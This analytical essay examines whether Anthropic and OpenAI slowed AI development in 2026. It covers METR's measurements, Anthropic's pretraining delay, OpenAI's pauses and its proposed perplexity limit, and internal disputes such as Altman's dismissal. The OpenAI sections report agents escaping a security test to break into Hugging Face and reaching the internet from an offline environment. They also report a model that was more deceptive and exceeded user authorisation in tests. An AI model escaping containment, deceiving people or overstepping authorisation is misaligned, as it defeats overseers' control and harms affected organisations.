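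Nearly nine-tenths of the period METR assessed came before Amodei called for a slowdown, so the assessment doesn't show whether Anthropic ignored its own advice. Several headlines presented it as evidence that the company had, including Infobae's, which means "Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI". METR measured progress over roughly the 13 months from October 2025, and its fieldwork ended on 29 October 2026, only 47 days after Amodei's essay. If Anthropic had cut its pace sharply in mid-September, METR's figure would have been almost the same.

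METR also measured speed, which alone does not reveal what Anthropic's leaders intended. Amodei had named faster progress as his first reason for concern, so the assessment supports a premise of his argument. But it is awkward for Anthropic because METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would halt progress over the next 12 months, although it has little confidence in that finding. If METR is right, nothing outside the company will slow Anthropic down soon, and its pace will depend largely on what its leaders decide.

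### The measures of 30 November

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published, and listed its shares ten days after that. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on 30 November. It addresses the old objection that Anthropic's presence speeds up the race it warns about, and Amodei accepts that the tension is real. He wants Anthropic to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because job candidates and customers reward companies that have them. That works best if Anthropic leads, but leading also accelerates the field.

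He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind, which weakens the case that a careful company has to stay ahead. thezvi responds to this concession by arguing that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that this is a bad trade if the best safety practices are still inadequate.

Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that he doesn't explain how the company would find out. Without a stated test, forecasters can hardly use the promise to predict what Anthropic will do.

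Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January, the most substantial of its new measures. It wanted at least six more weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Anyone who copies the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. The summer pause, by contrast, followed breaches by the company's own models.

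Amodei called six weeks very substantial in so close a race. Against a three-month lead, it would be about half. But the delay looks much smaller beside the acceleration that METR measured. Suppose Anthropic improves its models at 1.9 times the old rate and makes no progress at all for six weeks of a year. Its average for the year would be

1.9 × 46/52 ≈ 1.7 times the old rate.

To bring the average back to the old rate, Anthropic would have to stop for 52 × (1 − 1/1.9), or about 25 weeks. On the lower estimate of 1.4, it would need about 15 weeks. Six weeks would be enough only if the true figure were close to 1.1, the bottom of METR's range. The actual effect is even smaller because Anthropic continued its smaller experiments. Amodei did not promise a return to the old rate, and wrote in September that progress would still seem fast. The delay is a real disadvantage in a close race, but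 it reduces speed only modestly.

The 14-day wait affects the acceleration more directly, because it limits the use of new models in capabilities research. Its effect depends on how much better each model is than the one before, since researchers can keep using the older model. If models that advance the frontier finish training about every six weeks, as the three in METR's assessment roughly did, the newest would be unavailable for this work a third of the time. A researcher who uses a slightly older model for those two weeks loses far less than a third of her output. Anthropic describes the wait as experimental, and Amodei presents it as a small first step towards a speed limit. The Straits Times reported a delay in the full internal deployment of one model. That delay could matter more if it lasted longer than 14 days.

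Anthropic also put general releases of advanced models on hold. This is costly for a company with new shareholders, but only once it delays a release. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out 48 days apart, and another gap of that length would end on 27 December. If the hold ends before then, outsiders will have little reason to think it delayed anything. A longer hold would be better evidence of restraint, though it would not slow research inside the company.

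The effect of moving staff to safety work may last longest. Mathur reported that 100 people moved. Researchers who leave capabilities work no longer help build the next model, and a company can't recover those months of work by changing a release date. How much this slows Anthropic depends on who moved, for how long, and what they work on now. Research on making models reliable can also make them more useful to customers.

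### Doubts about the delay

The timing made people suspicious from the start. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it proposed a slowdown. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. Outlook India noted that it had already submitted a confidential draft prospectus. A leading company has an interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead, and a reputation for care may attract investors and customers.

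Karpf's argument gives a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it explains less well why Anthropic delayed its own training. The delay puts at risk the lead that a common limit would protect. If Amodei wanted only the commercial benefit, he could have kept calling for rules without delaying the training.

That reply assumes that Anthropic actually moved the date. As Tech Trenches objected, no outsider saw the original schedule, and a company can always claim a delay by saying it had planned to start earlier. A reader called Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a group of models and would now spend its time and computing power on their later training, as part of a normal cycle.

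METR's findings make this explanation quite plausible. Anthropic had completed three unreleased models between July and October, so it would have had plenty to do in November without starting another. But it could also have planned to start the next model while it refined those, and then delayed it because its security was not good enough. Records of when Anthropic had reserved chips for the run would help show whether there was a delay.

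The prospectus of 26 October is the strongest evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk. Sceptics cite the filing to argue that Amodei presented old news as a new sacrifice on 30 November, and they have a point about the presentation. But if the filing and the essay describe the same delay, the early disclosure makes it more credible, because Anthropic told investors about a cost before asking them to buy shares. The early disclosure also means that Anthropic decided on the delay either before the first essay or within 44 days after it. If the decision came first, the essay could not have predicted the delay.

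Sceptics also point out that Anthropic's shares rose after the second essay, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss. This objection is hard to reconcile with the previous one. If investors had known about the delay since October, the share price already reflected it when trading began, so the rise on 30 November can't measure its cost. Investors may have liked something else in the essay or reacted to unrelated news. Even if the delay did cause the rise, that would not prove the delay was fake, since better security for a company's most valuable asset can be good for both safety and shareholders.

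Two other readers of the post pointed to what Anthropic would lose by lying. Jacob Young, replying to Archimedes, thought that if such a public claim were false, an employee would be provoked into exposing it. Afterimage argued in another comment that a mostly fake pause would lose trust for very little gain. These are fair reasons to think the company did not invent the delay outright, but weaker reasons to think it did not exaggerate, because employees may disagree about which of several planned dates was the real one, and few people would risk their jobs over that. A third reader, RogerDearnaley, made the stronger point that the delay came with other sacrifices, above all moving researchers to safety work. One of these measures could be something Anthropic wanted to do anyway under a convenient label, but it is less likely that all of them were.

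A reader of the September essay would have expected Anthropic to let evaluators in, support common limits and otherwise keep going. Opus 5.5 and the November releases fit that expectation. The pretraining delay would probably have been a surprise, since neither rivals nor governments had agreed to any limit, and it suggests that Anthropic did slightly more alone than its leader had promised. But RogerDearnaley noted that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. Anthropic may have accepted a six-week delay because its closest rival was losing time too, in which case its restraint depended on the rival's slowdown even without an agreement.

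Outsiders will find it hard to verify the start of pretraining in January. Embedded evaluators could check the plans, the chip reservations and the state of the security work, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. McCandlish said METR's assessment was not part of that arrangement because the assessment started well before it. thezvi reports that evaluators have so far received less than the "employee-like" access Amodei promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

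## Did OpenAI slow down because of its views or because of events?

OpenAI stopped or restricted work on its most capable models several times in the second half of 2026. From August onwards, each stop followed an incident or a worrying test result, and most of its leaders' calls for a slower pace came after the first of these stops. That order suggests OpenAI slowed down because of events, but it had said for years that it would respond to danger in roughly this way.

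### OpenAI's record before 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in stages, and the full model came out in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This nine-month delay is the clearest early case of OpenAI holding back because of its beliefs, since no accident forced it. But OpenAI gave up little by waiting because it had no product to sell, and it was worried about misuse rather than extinction.

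In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He came to favour gradual deployment, in which a company releases each improved model so that society can adapt and the company can learn what goes wrong. He has defended the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT on these grounds, saying that a public demo would help make the models better and safer. Fast Company's *Sam Altman offers clues about where OpenAI is headed* quotes him recalling that the rest of the company thought the launch was a bad decision and the product wasn't ready. OpenAI was then holding back a stronger model, GPT-4, which it had finished training in August 2022 and tested for months before releasing it in March 2023.

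Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) defended gradual deployment and warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world. It also said that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. Altman had therefore raised the idea of pacing by agreement three years before he endorsed it in 2026, but without giving a date or threshold.

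In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download, for the second time that summer. Altman wanted more safety tests because a model's weights can't be recalled once they are public, the Greek news site Liberal.gr reported. In December he declared a "code red" because Google was catching up. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reported that he wanted staff to set side projects aside for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT. The same month, OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A forecaster who knew this record would have expected OpenAI to delay some models over specific dangers but otherwise to compete hard.

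### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed limits on a long-horizon model, one designed to work on long tasks with little supervision. The disclosure came after the limits, so it could not have helped anyone predict them. The same month, a swarm of its agents escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The decisions that followed are easier to date:

| Date | What OpenAI held back | What came first | What happened next |
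|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Tests of Astra's hacking ability | Work resumed in stages |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | The July incident and the Astra tests | The pause lasted two weeks, and the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| 3 September | Astra's strongest cyber functions | Further tests of Astra | OpenAI released the rest of the model |
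| 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | An incident that day | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November |

Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability at which the company's own rules, dating from April 2025, required safeguards during development. Altman's comments that day did not suggest that he now favoured a general slowdown. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*, he said the company needed "a little longer" to release Astra safely, "but hopefully not too long". Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming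 model* (2026) reported that he also opposed keeping powerful models "to a chosen few".

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains OpenAI's wider August pause, citing both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra tests. OpenAI added that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work on safeguards more urgent. Mia Glaese, its head of research, put more weight on the incident, telling reporters that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another like it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

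OpenAI paused a large training run but continued smaller ones, partly to gather evidence about how the models behaved, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The pause was narrower than some headlines implied. Many Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure computer systems on 18 August. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI restarted the large run ten days later, after strengthening its training environments.

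OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after Altman asked for a little longer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. The safeguards restricted who could use which functions much more than they affected how soon the model came out.

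On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. The rules OpenAI had described in August required staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September.

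The resulting pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to repair weaknesses and tighten its network, and it resumed training without internet access. It announced this on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had restarted. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in an earlier review and said in October that they had not verified the repairs.

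OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It was not the model involved in the September incident, and OpenAI reported no accident with it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between the model's greater persistence on hard tasks and the risk that it would do things nobody had approved.

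This is the best evidence from 2026 that OpenAI would hold back a finished model before it did any harm. But a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so a company with no fear of catastrophe might have delayed it too. The gap in releases was short. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and a smaller related model, Sol 6.2, by Thanksgiving, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

### What the pauses cost

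The August and September pauses together lasted about 25 days. The frontier usually gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so OpenAI would have lost about one point if all its progress had stopped on those days. The actual loss was probably smaller, since some research continued. A pause could still matter more than this estimate suggests if it delayed one large training run that much later work depended on.

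The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated in August that the monitoring added 20 percent to the computing power needed for the activity it covered. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could then do only 1/1.2, or 83 percent, as much of that work, which is like losing two months of it every year. An ongoing slowdown of this kind is better evidence of a lasting change than a pause is, provided that OpenAI keeps the monitoring in place after public attention fades.

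OpenAI disclosed in November that its pretraining progress had accelerated steeply during 2026, mainly because of earlier investment in research and computing and partly because of automation. Its pauses, like Anthropic's delay, slowed development that was otherwise accelerating.

### Leaders' statements in September

On 6 September, three days after the release of Astra, Pachocki published an essay, "An Alien Mind". He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI had restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run nine days before the essay appeared. The restart is compatible with his statement because of the words "for much longer", but that phrase doesn't specify when the company would have to slow down.

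On 12 September, the day he endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" given concerns about AI safety. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* presents this as delaying the listing to 2027 at the earliest. But it also reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees in August that a listing could come as early as 2027. If that was already the earliest realistic date, Altman gave up very little. His remark does not show that OpenAI sacrificed a planned listing for safety, though a private company may find it easier than a public one to accept a costly pause.

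A few days later, Altman explained that by pacing he did not mean stopping, but he accepted that safeguards would slow progress. OpenAI had begun to write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe enough, before any reinforcement-learning run likely to make a model much more capable. He said companies need not wait for legislation to start such work, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. This went further than asking for a common rule, since it committed OpenAI to extra work whatever its rivals did.

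Altman's endorsement added at most a little to what a forecaster could already have predicted about the September pause. It came eight days before the pause, which is consistent with his words predicting it, but OpenAI was still training a frontier research model when an agent got out on 20 September. A forecaster could not have known that this would happen. She could have predicted that OpenAI would pause if it did, but the August pause had already given her good reason to expect that.

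### A proposed limit on perplexity

Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November. He wanted developers to agree on limits that no model should pass until people had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Progress towards the limits would be measured partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

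log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

Raising e to this number gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and a perplexity of 1 means it predicts every token perfectly. OpenAI measured its models on its own unpublished computer code. The table uses figures from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and converts them on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms. The Microsoft figure comes from Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026).

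| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Nobody has agreed on where the first limit should be. If it were 0.70, the OpenAI model at 0.76 would be 0.06 away, less than the distance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Microsoft's model would be twice as far away. The limit would stop OpenAI before Microsoft, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to hold others back. Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, supported the effort.

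A limit on perplexity alone would miss much of what worried OpenAI in 2026. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. Reinforcement learning, the stage OpenAI paused in August, develops this reasoning. A company could therefore stay at 0.71 indefinitely and keep training more capable agents. To prevent this, a limit would also need to use other measurements, as Pachocki proposes.

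Pachocki's reasons were mostly about the future. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that he expected AI research to produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, while methods of checking models' alignment got worse. His argument doesn't depend on an incident having occurred, but it does rely on recent experience, because he cited the sudden run of mathematical results as a preview of what might happen in AI research.

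Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a changing limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and wrote that OpenAI would rather never build it than build it in a way that surrendered human control. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman admitted this was "not a natural position for me" because he loves technological acceleration. This supports the idea that his views on limits had changed, though his 2023 essay had already suggested a limit.

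Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay does not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Until these questions are settled, OpenAI can support the limit without changing any training plan. OpenAI did make a small concession by publishing its perplexity figures, which showed competitors how far it had got.

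The essay's account of September also omits the incident that led OpenAI to pause. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused "to undertake safety and security work," so a reader who knew only the essay might think OpenAI had decided to pause in advance, on principle.

### Events, views or outside pressure?

The case that events slowed OpenAI down is strong. An incident or a test result preceded every stop from August onwards, and OpenAI cited these as its reasons. Altman's language also changed after these events. In 2025 he expected a manageable transition, but by November 2026 he wanted limits on superintelligence. Events could have caused both the stops and the new language, as accidents did in the invented example of 100 releases.

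But events do not explain everything. In July, a swarm of agents broke into another company's systems. In September, one agent reached an outside chatbot, and OpenAI contained the incident the same day. If the size of the event had determined the response, the September response should have been much milder. Instead, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models for almost as long as the August pause lasted. Altman and Pachocki had by then publicly committed to a slower pace, which may have made a broad pause more likely. But the September incident also showed that two months of repairs had failed, which alone could justify a broad pause.

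Long-held views could have determined how OpenAI responded to these events. Altman's belief in gradual deployment fits best, since his fear of extinction does little to explain why Astra came out 27 days after the warning about it. A company that believes in learning from use will keep releasing models, pause when something goes wrong, fix the problem and continue. From outside, it looks almost the same as a company that has no particular philosophy and reacts to accidents.

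Pauses after incidents are weak evidence about whether OpenAI's views affected its pace. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that events alone drove OpenAI and that its views shaped the response. If a pause after an incident is 90 percent likely under both explanations, seeing one leaves the odds at 50–50. A delay with no incident is more informative. If it is 50 percent likely when views matter and 10 percent likely when they don't, seeing one raises the probability that views matter to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83 percent. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is the closest case to such a delay, but commercial reasons could also explain it. If a company that cared only about its product had a 40 percent chance of shelving the model, the probability that views matter rises only to 56 percent.

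Legal and political pressure is harder to assess because it pushed in different directions. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or complain to a regulator. Stopping the agents and repairing its systems would help OpenAI's defence if they did. But the US government was not asking for a general slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Pressure therefore explains the security work better than it explains Pachocki's call for limits on capability.

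Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, while its leaders warned of danger. If he is right, OpenAI's voluntary measures may have been partly a way to avoid binding ones. However, OpenAI did support a state bill in Illinois, SB 315.

Internal records could show which explanation is right. A draft plan for a broad pause, dated before 20 September, would suggest that the incident affected only the timing. Legal advice or messages from officials just before a decision would suggest that OpenAI acted under pressure. A comparison with Meta would also help, because Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems. If Meta kept training at full speed after a similar breach, that would be some evidence that leaders' views matter, though the two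 companies may have faced different legal risks.

A more direct test will come if OpenAI approaches a log-perplexity of 0.70 before other developers have agreed to any limit. OpenAI expects major new abilities at that level but doesn't know what they will be. If its leaders' stated views determine its pace, it should stop or slow down before reaching 0.70, even if nothing has gone wrong. If it continues until the next incident, gradual deployment will have predicted its pace better than the November essay.

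## Do disputes over speed inside companies follow views on risk?

In most of the best-known disputes inside AI companies, both sides had said that AI could be extremely dangerous. They disagreed about whether to trust the chief executive, how to divide computing power, or what one company could achieve while its rivals kept racing.

A dispute is good evidence that views on risk determine pace only if the two sides stated different views of the danger, wanted to build at different speeds, and were arguing over a decision about pace. Executives who agree about the danger may still argue over a release date, and a dispute between executives who disagree about the danger may only be about who should run the company.

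### The founders of Anthropic leave OpenAI

In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. Several colleagues left with him, and the group announced Anthropic in May 2021. People often say the group left because OpenAI was building too fast.

The public statements of Amodei's group and Altman don't show that one side feared AI and the other didn't. Altman had been warning about superhuman AI since 2015. Amodei had co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and by his later account his group believed more strongly than most that models would keep improving with more computing power. The group also believed that larger models would not become safe without separate work on safety.

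Accounts of the split disagree about the role of commerce. OpenAI wrote at the time that the departing group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Amodei denied leaving over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because he objected to selling models, and pointed out that he had helped commercialise GPT-3. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. OpenAI's statement is closer to the event, and by 2024 Anthropic was selling models itself, which gave Amodei a reason to play down any earlier objection.

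Nobody has identified a training run or a release that Anthropic's founders tried to stop before they left. They may still have wanted a more cautious company, and Anthropic was more cautious in 2022, when it held back the first version of Claude. But the split turned one frontier developer into two. If more competitors make a race faster, as in Gan's model, a dispute among people who all worried about AI probably sped up AI development.

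### The dismissal and return of Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. In the popular account, safety advocates on the board tried and failed to stop an accelerationist. The four directors who voted to dismiss him were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Altman returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

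The account is plausible because Sutskever was leading a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, and Toner and McCauley both had links to effective altruism. The board soon replaced Altman with Emmett Shear, who had said publicly that he wanted AI development to slow down sharply. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that, in the days after Altman was dismissed, the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI.

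The directors gave a different reason on the day they removed Altman. They wrote that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and did not mention safety or speed. Shear wrote within days that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He favoured a slowdown, so he would have had little reason to hide it if the board had acted to slow development.

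The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents for OpenAI. According to the summary of findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The review also found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. This is the most direct evidence against the popular account, though OpenAI did not publish the full findings, and the directors who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

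In a podcast interview that May, Toner said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety procedures. She also accused him of lying to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, responded by repeating WilmerHale's conclusion.

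Toner and WilmerHale agree that the directors had lost trust in Altman but disagree about whether safety had anything to do with it. If Toner is right, Altman misreported some safety matters, so the summary separates the loss of trust from safety concerns when the two were connected. A director who thinks a model is harmless can still object that the chief executive misled her about who approved it, because she will need accurate information when a model is dangerous.

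In the spring of 2026, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced sworn testimony on the same events. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer in 2023 and briefly replaced Altman, said he told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Other executives and directors described him as resisting the board's oversight. Altman disagreed, saying that there had been misunderstandings and that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

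Sutskever testified that he had been weighing his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, which dates them to around the launch of ChatGPT. A rival explanation comes from a 2023 Reuters report that researchers had warned the board about a powerful new discovery. A discovery in the weeks before the dismissal might have affected its timing, but it can't have caused concerns that were already a year old.

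The closest link to an actual release is a deployment of GPT-4 in India, which TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes as one of the red flags that led to the dismissal. According to earlier press reports, Microsoft had tested the model there before its joint safety board with OpenAI approved it, and the directors heard about this by chance. Counting a skipped safety check among the causes conflicts more sharply with WilmerHale's summary. But the directors seem to have objected that someone had bypassed the procedure and not told them. Nobody testified that they wanted GPT-4 withdrawn or the next model postponed.

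The verdict doesn't resolve any of this, because the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and never reached Musk's allegations, as The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form. On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

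The remaining evidence is testimony from people who spoke under oath and faced cross-examination, but a competitor had brought the case. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to distrust Altman, so they had strong reason to bring out evidence of dishonesty and little reason to ask whether the board had wanted slower releases.

Even so, the evidence about Altman's dismissal fits a dispute over trust and control much better than one over the size of the risk. Altman and Sutskever had both signed the extinction statement six months earlier. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman but stayed on the board that reinstated him, which would be odd if the vote had been about accelerationism. Sutskever and Murati joined the employees who demanded Altman's return. They could have done so to save the company from collapse, but that would still mean they cared more about keeping OpenAI together than about stopping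 Altman from setting its pace.

Trust can still affect speed later, because a board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it can't hold back a model it would consider dangerous. If the old board had been slowing OpenAI down, releases should have sped up after it was gone. OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-4o, in May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4 and six months after the dispute. There was no obvious rush, but models take so long to develop that a change of directors might not affect release dates within a year.

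### The Superalignment departures

Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Leike explained on X why he had left OpenAI. He had disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities for some time, his team had struggled to get computing power, and safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He also wrote that building machines smarter than people is inherently dangerous. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The two men agreed in public about the danger and the need for more safety work, but Leike did not believe the company would do it.

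Computing power was the clearest point of dispute. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the supply it had secured by July 2023, for use over four years. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. Any chips the team used could not have been used for training or selling models, so this was indirectly a dispute about speed. But keeping the promise would have slowed OpenAI only modestly, because it was acquiring chips rapidly. If its supply had grown fivefold, the promised amount would have been 4 percent of the total.

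The two men's next jobs also suggest that they had not been asking OpenAI to stop. Leike joined Anthropic, another frontier developer, within two weeks. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose founders announced that they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". That condition could require long delays, but someone who left OpenAI because he wanted AI built slowly would hardly choose this plan.

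Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the same team, is an even clearer case. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, but he attributed the dismissal partly to a memo he had written warning the board about weak security. He took the danger of superintelligence very seriously, yet argued that America had to stay ahead in the race to build it.

Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, came closer to questioning the race itself when she testified in Musk's lawsuit. She accepted that OpenAI needed huge amounts of computing power to develop commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. In effect, Campbell and OpenAI disagreed about whether a company has to be at the frontier to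 make AI go well. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI, which suggests she did not think it would be safer to leave the race to companies like his.

Silence from others who left is hard to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). They asked for protection from retaliation but did not ask either company to delay a model.

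### The resignations of Coxon and Benton

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei called for a slower pace. Unlike Leike, he had worked on making models more capable, spending about three years in pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Because Hubinger agreed with Coxon but stayed at Anthropic, their views on the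 danger could not have predicted which of them would resign.

Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking its promises either. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but thought pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. He had left OpenAI earlier in the year to join Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he found its efforts earnest, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Common Dreams. He concluded that no company could do this work responsibly. He was therefore rejecting the argument that a careful company makes the race safer by joining it, though he had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

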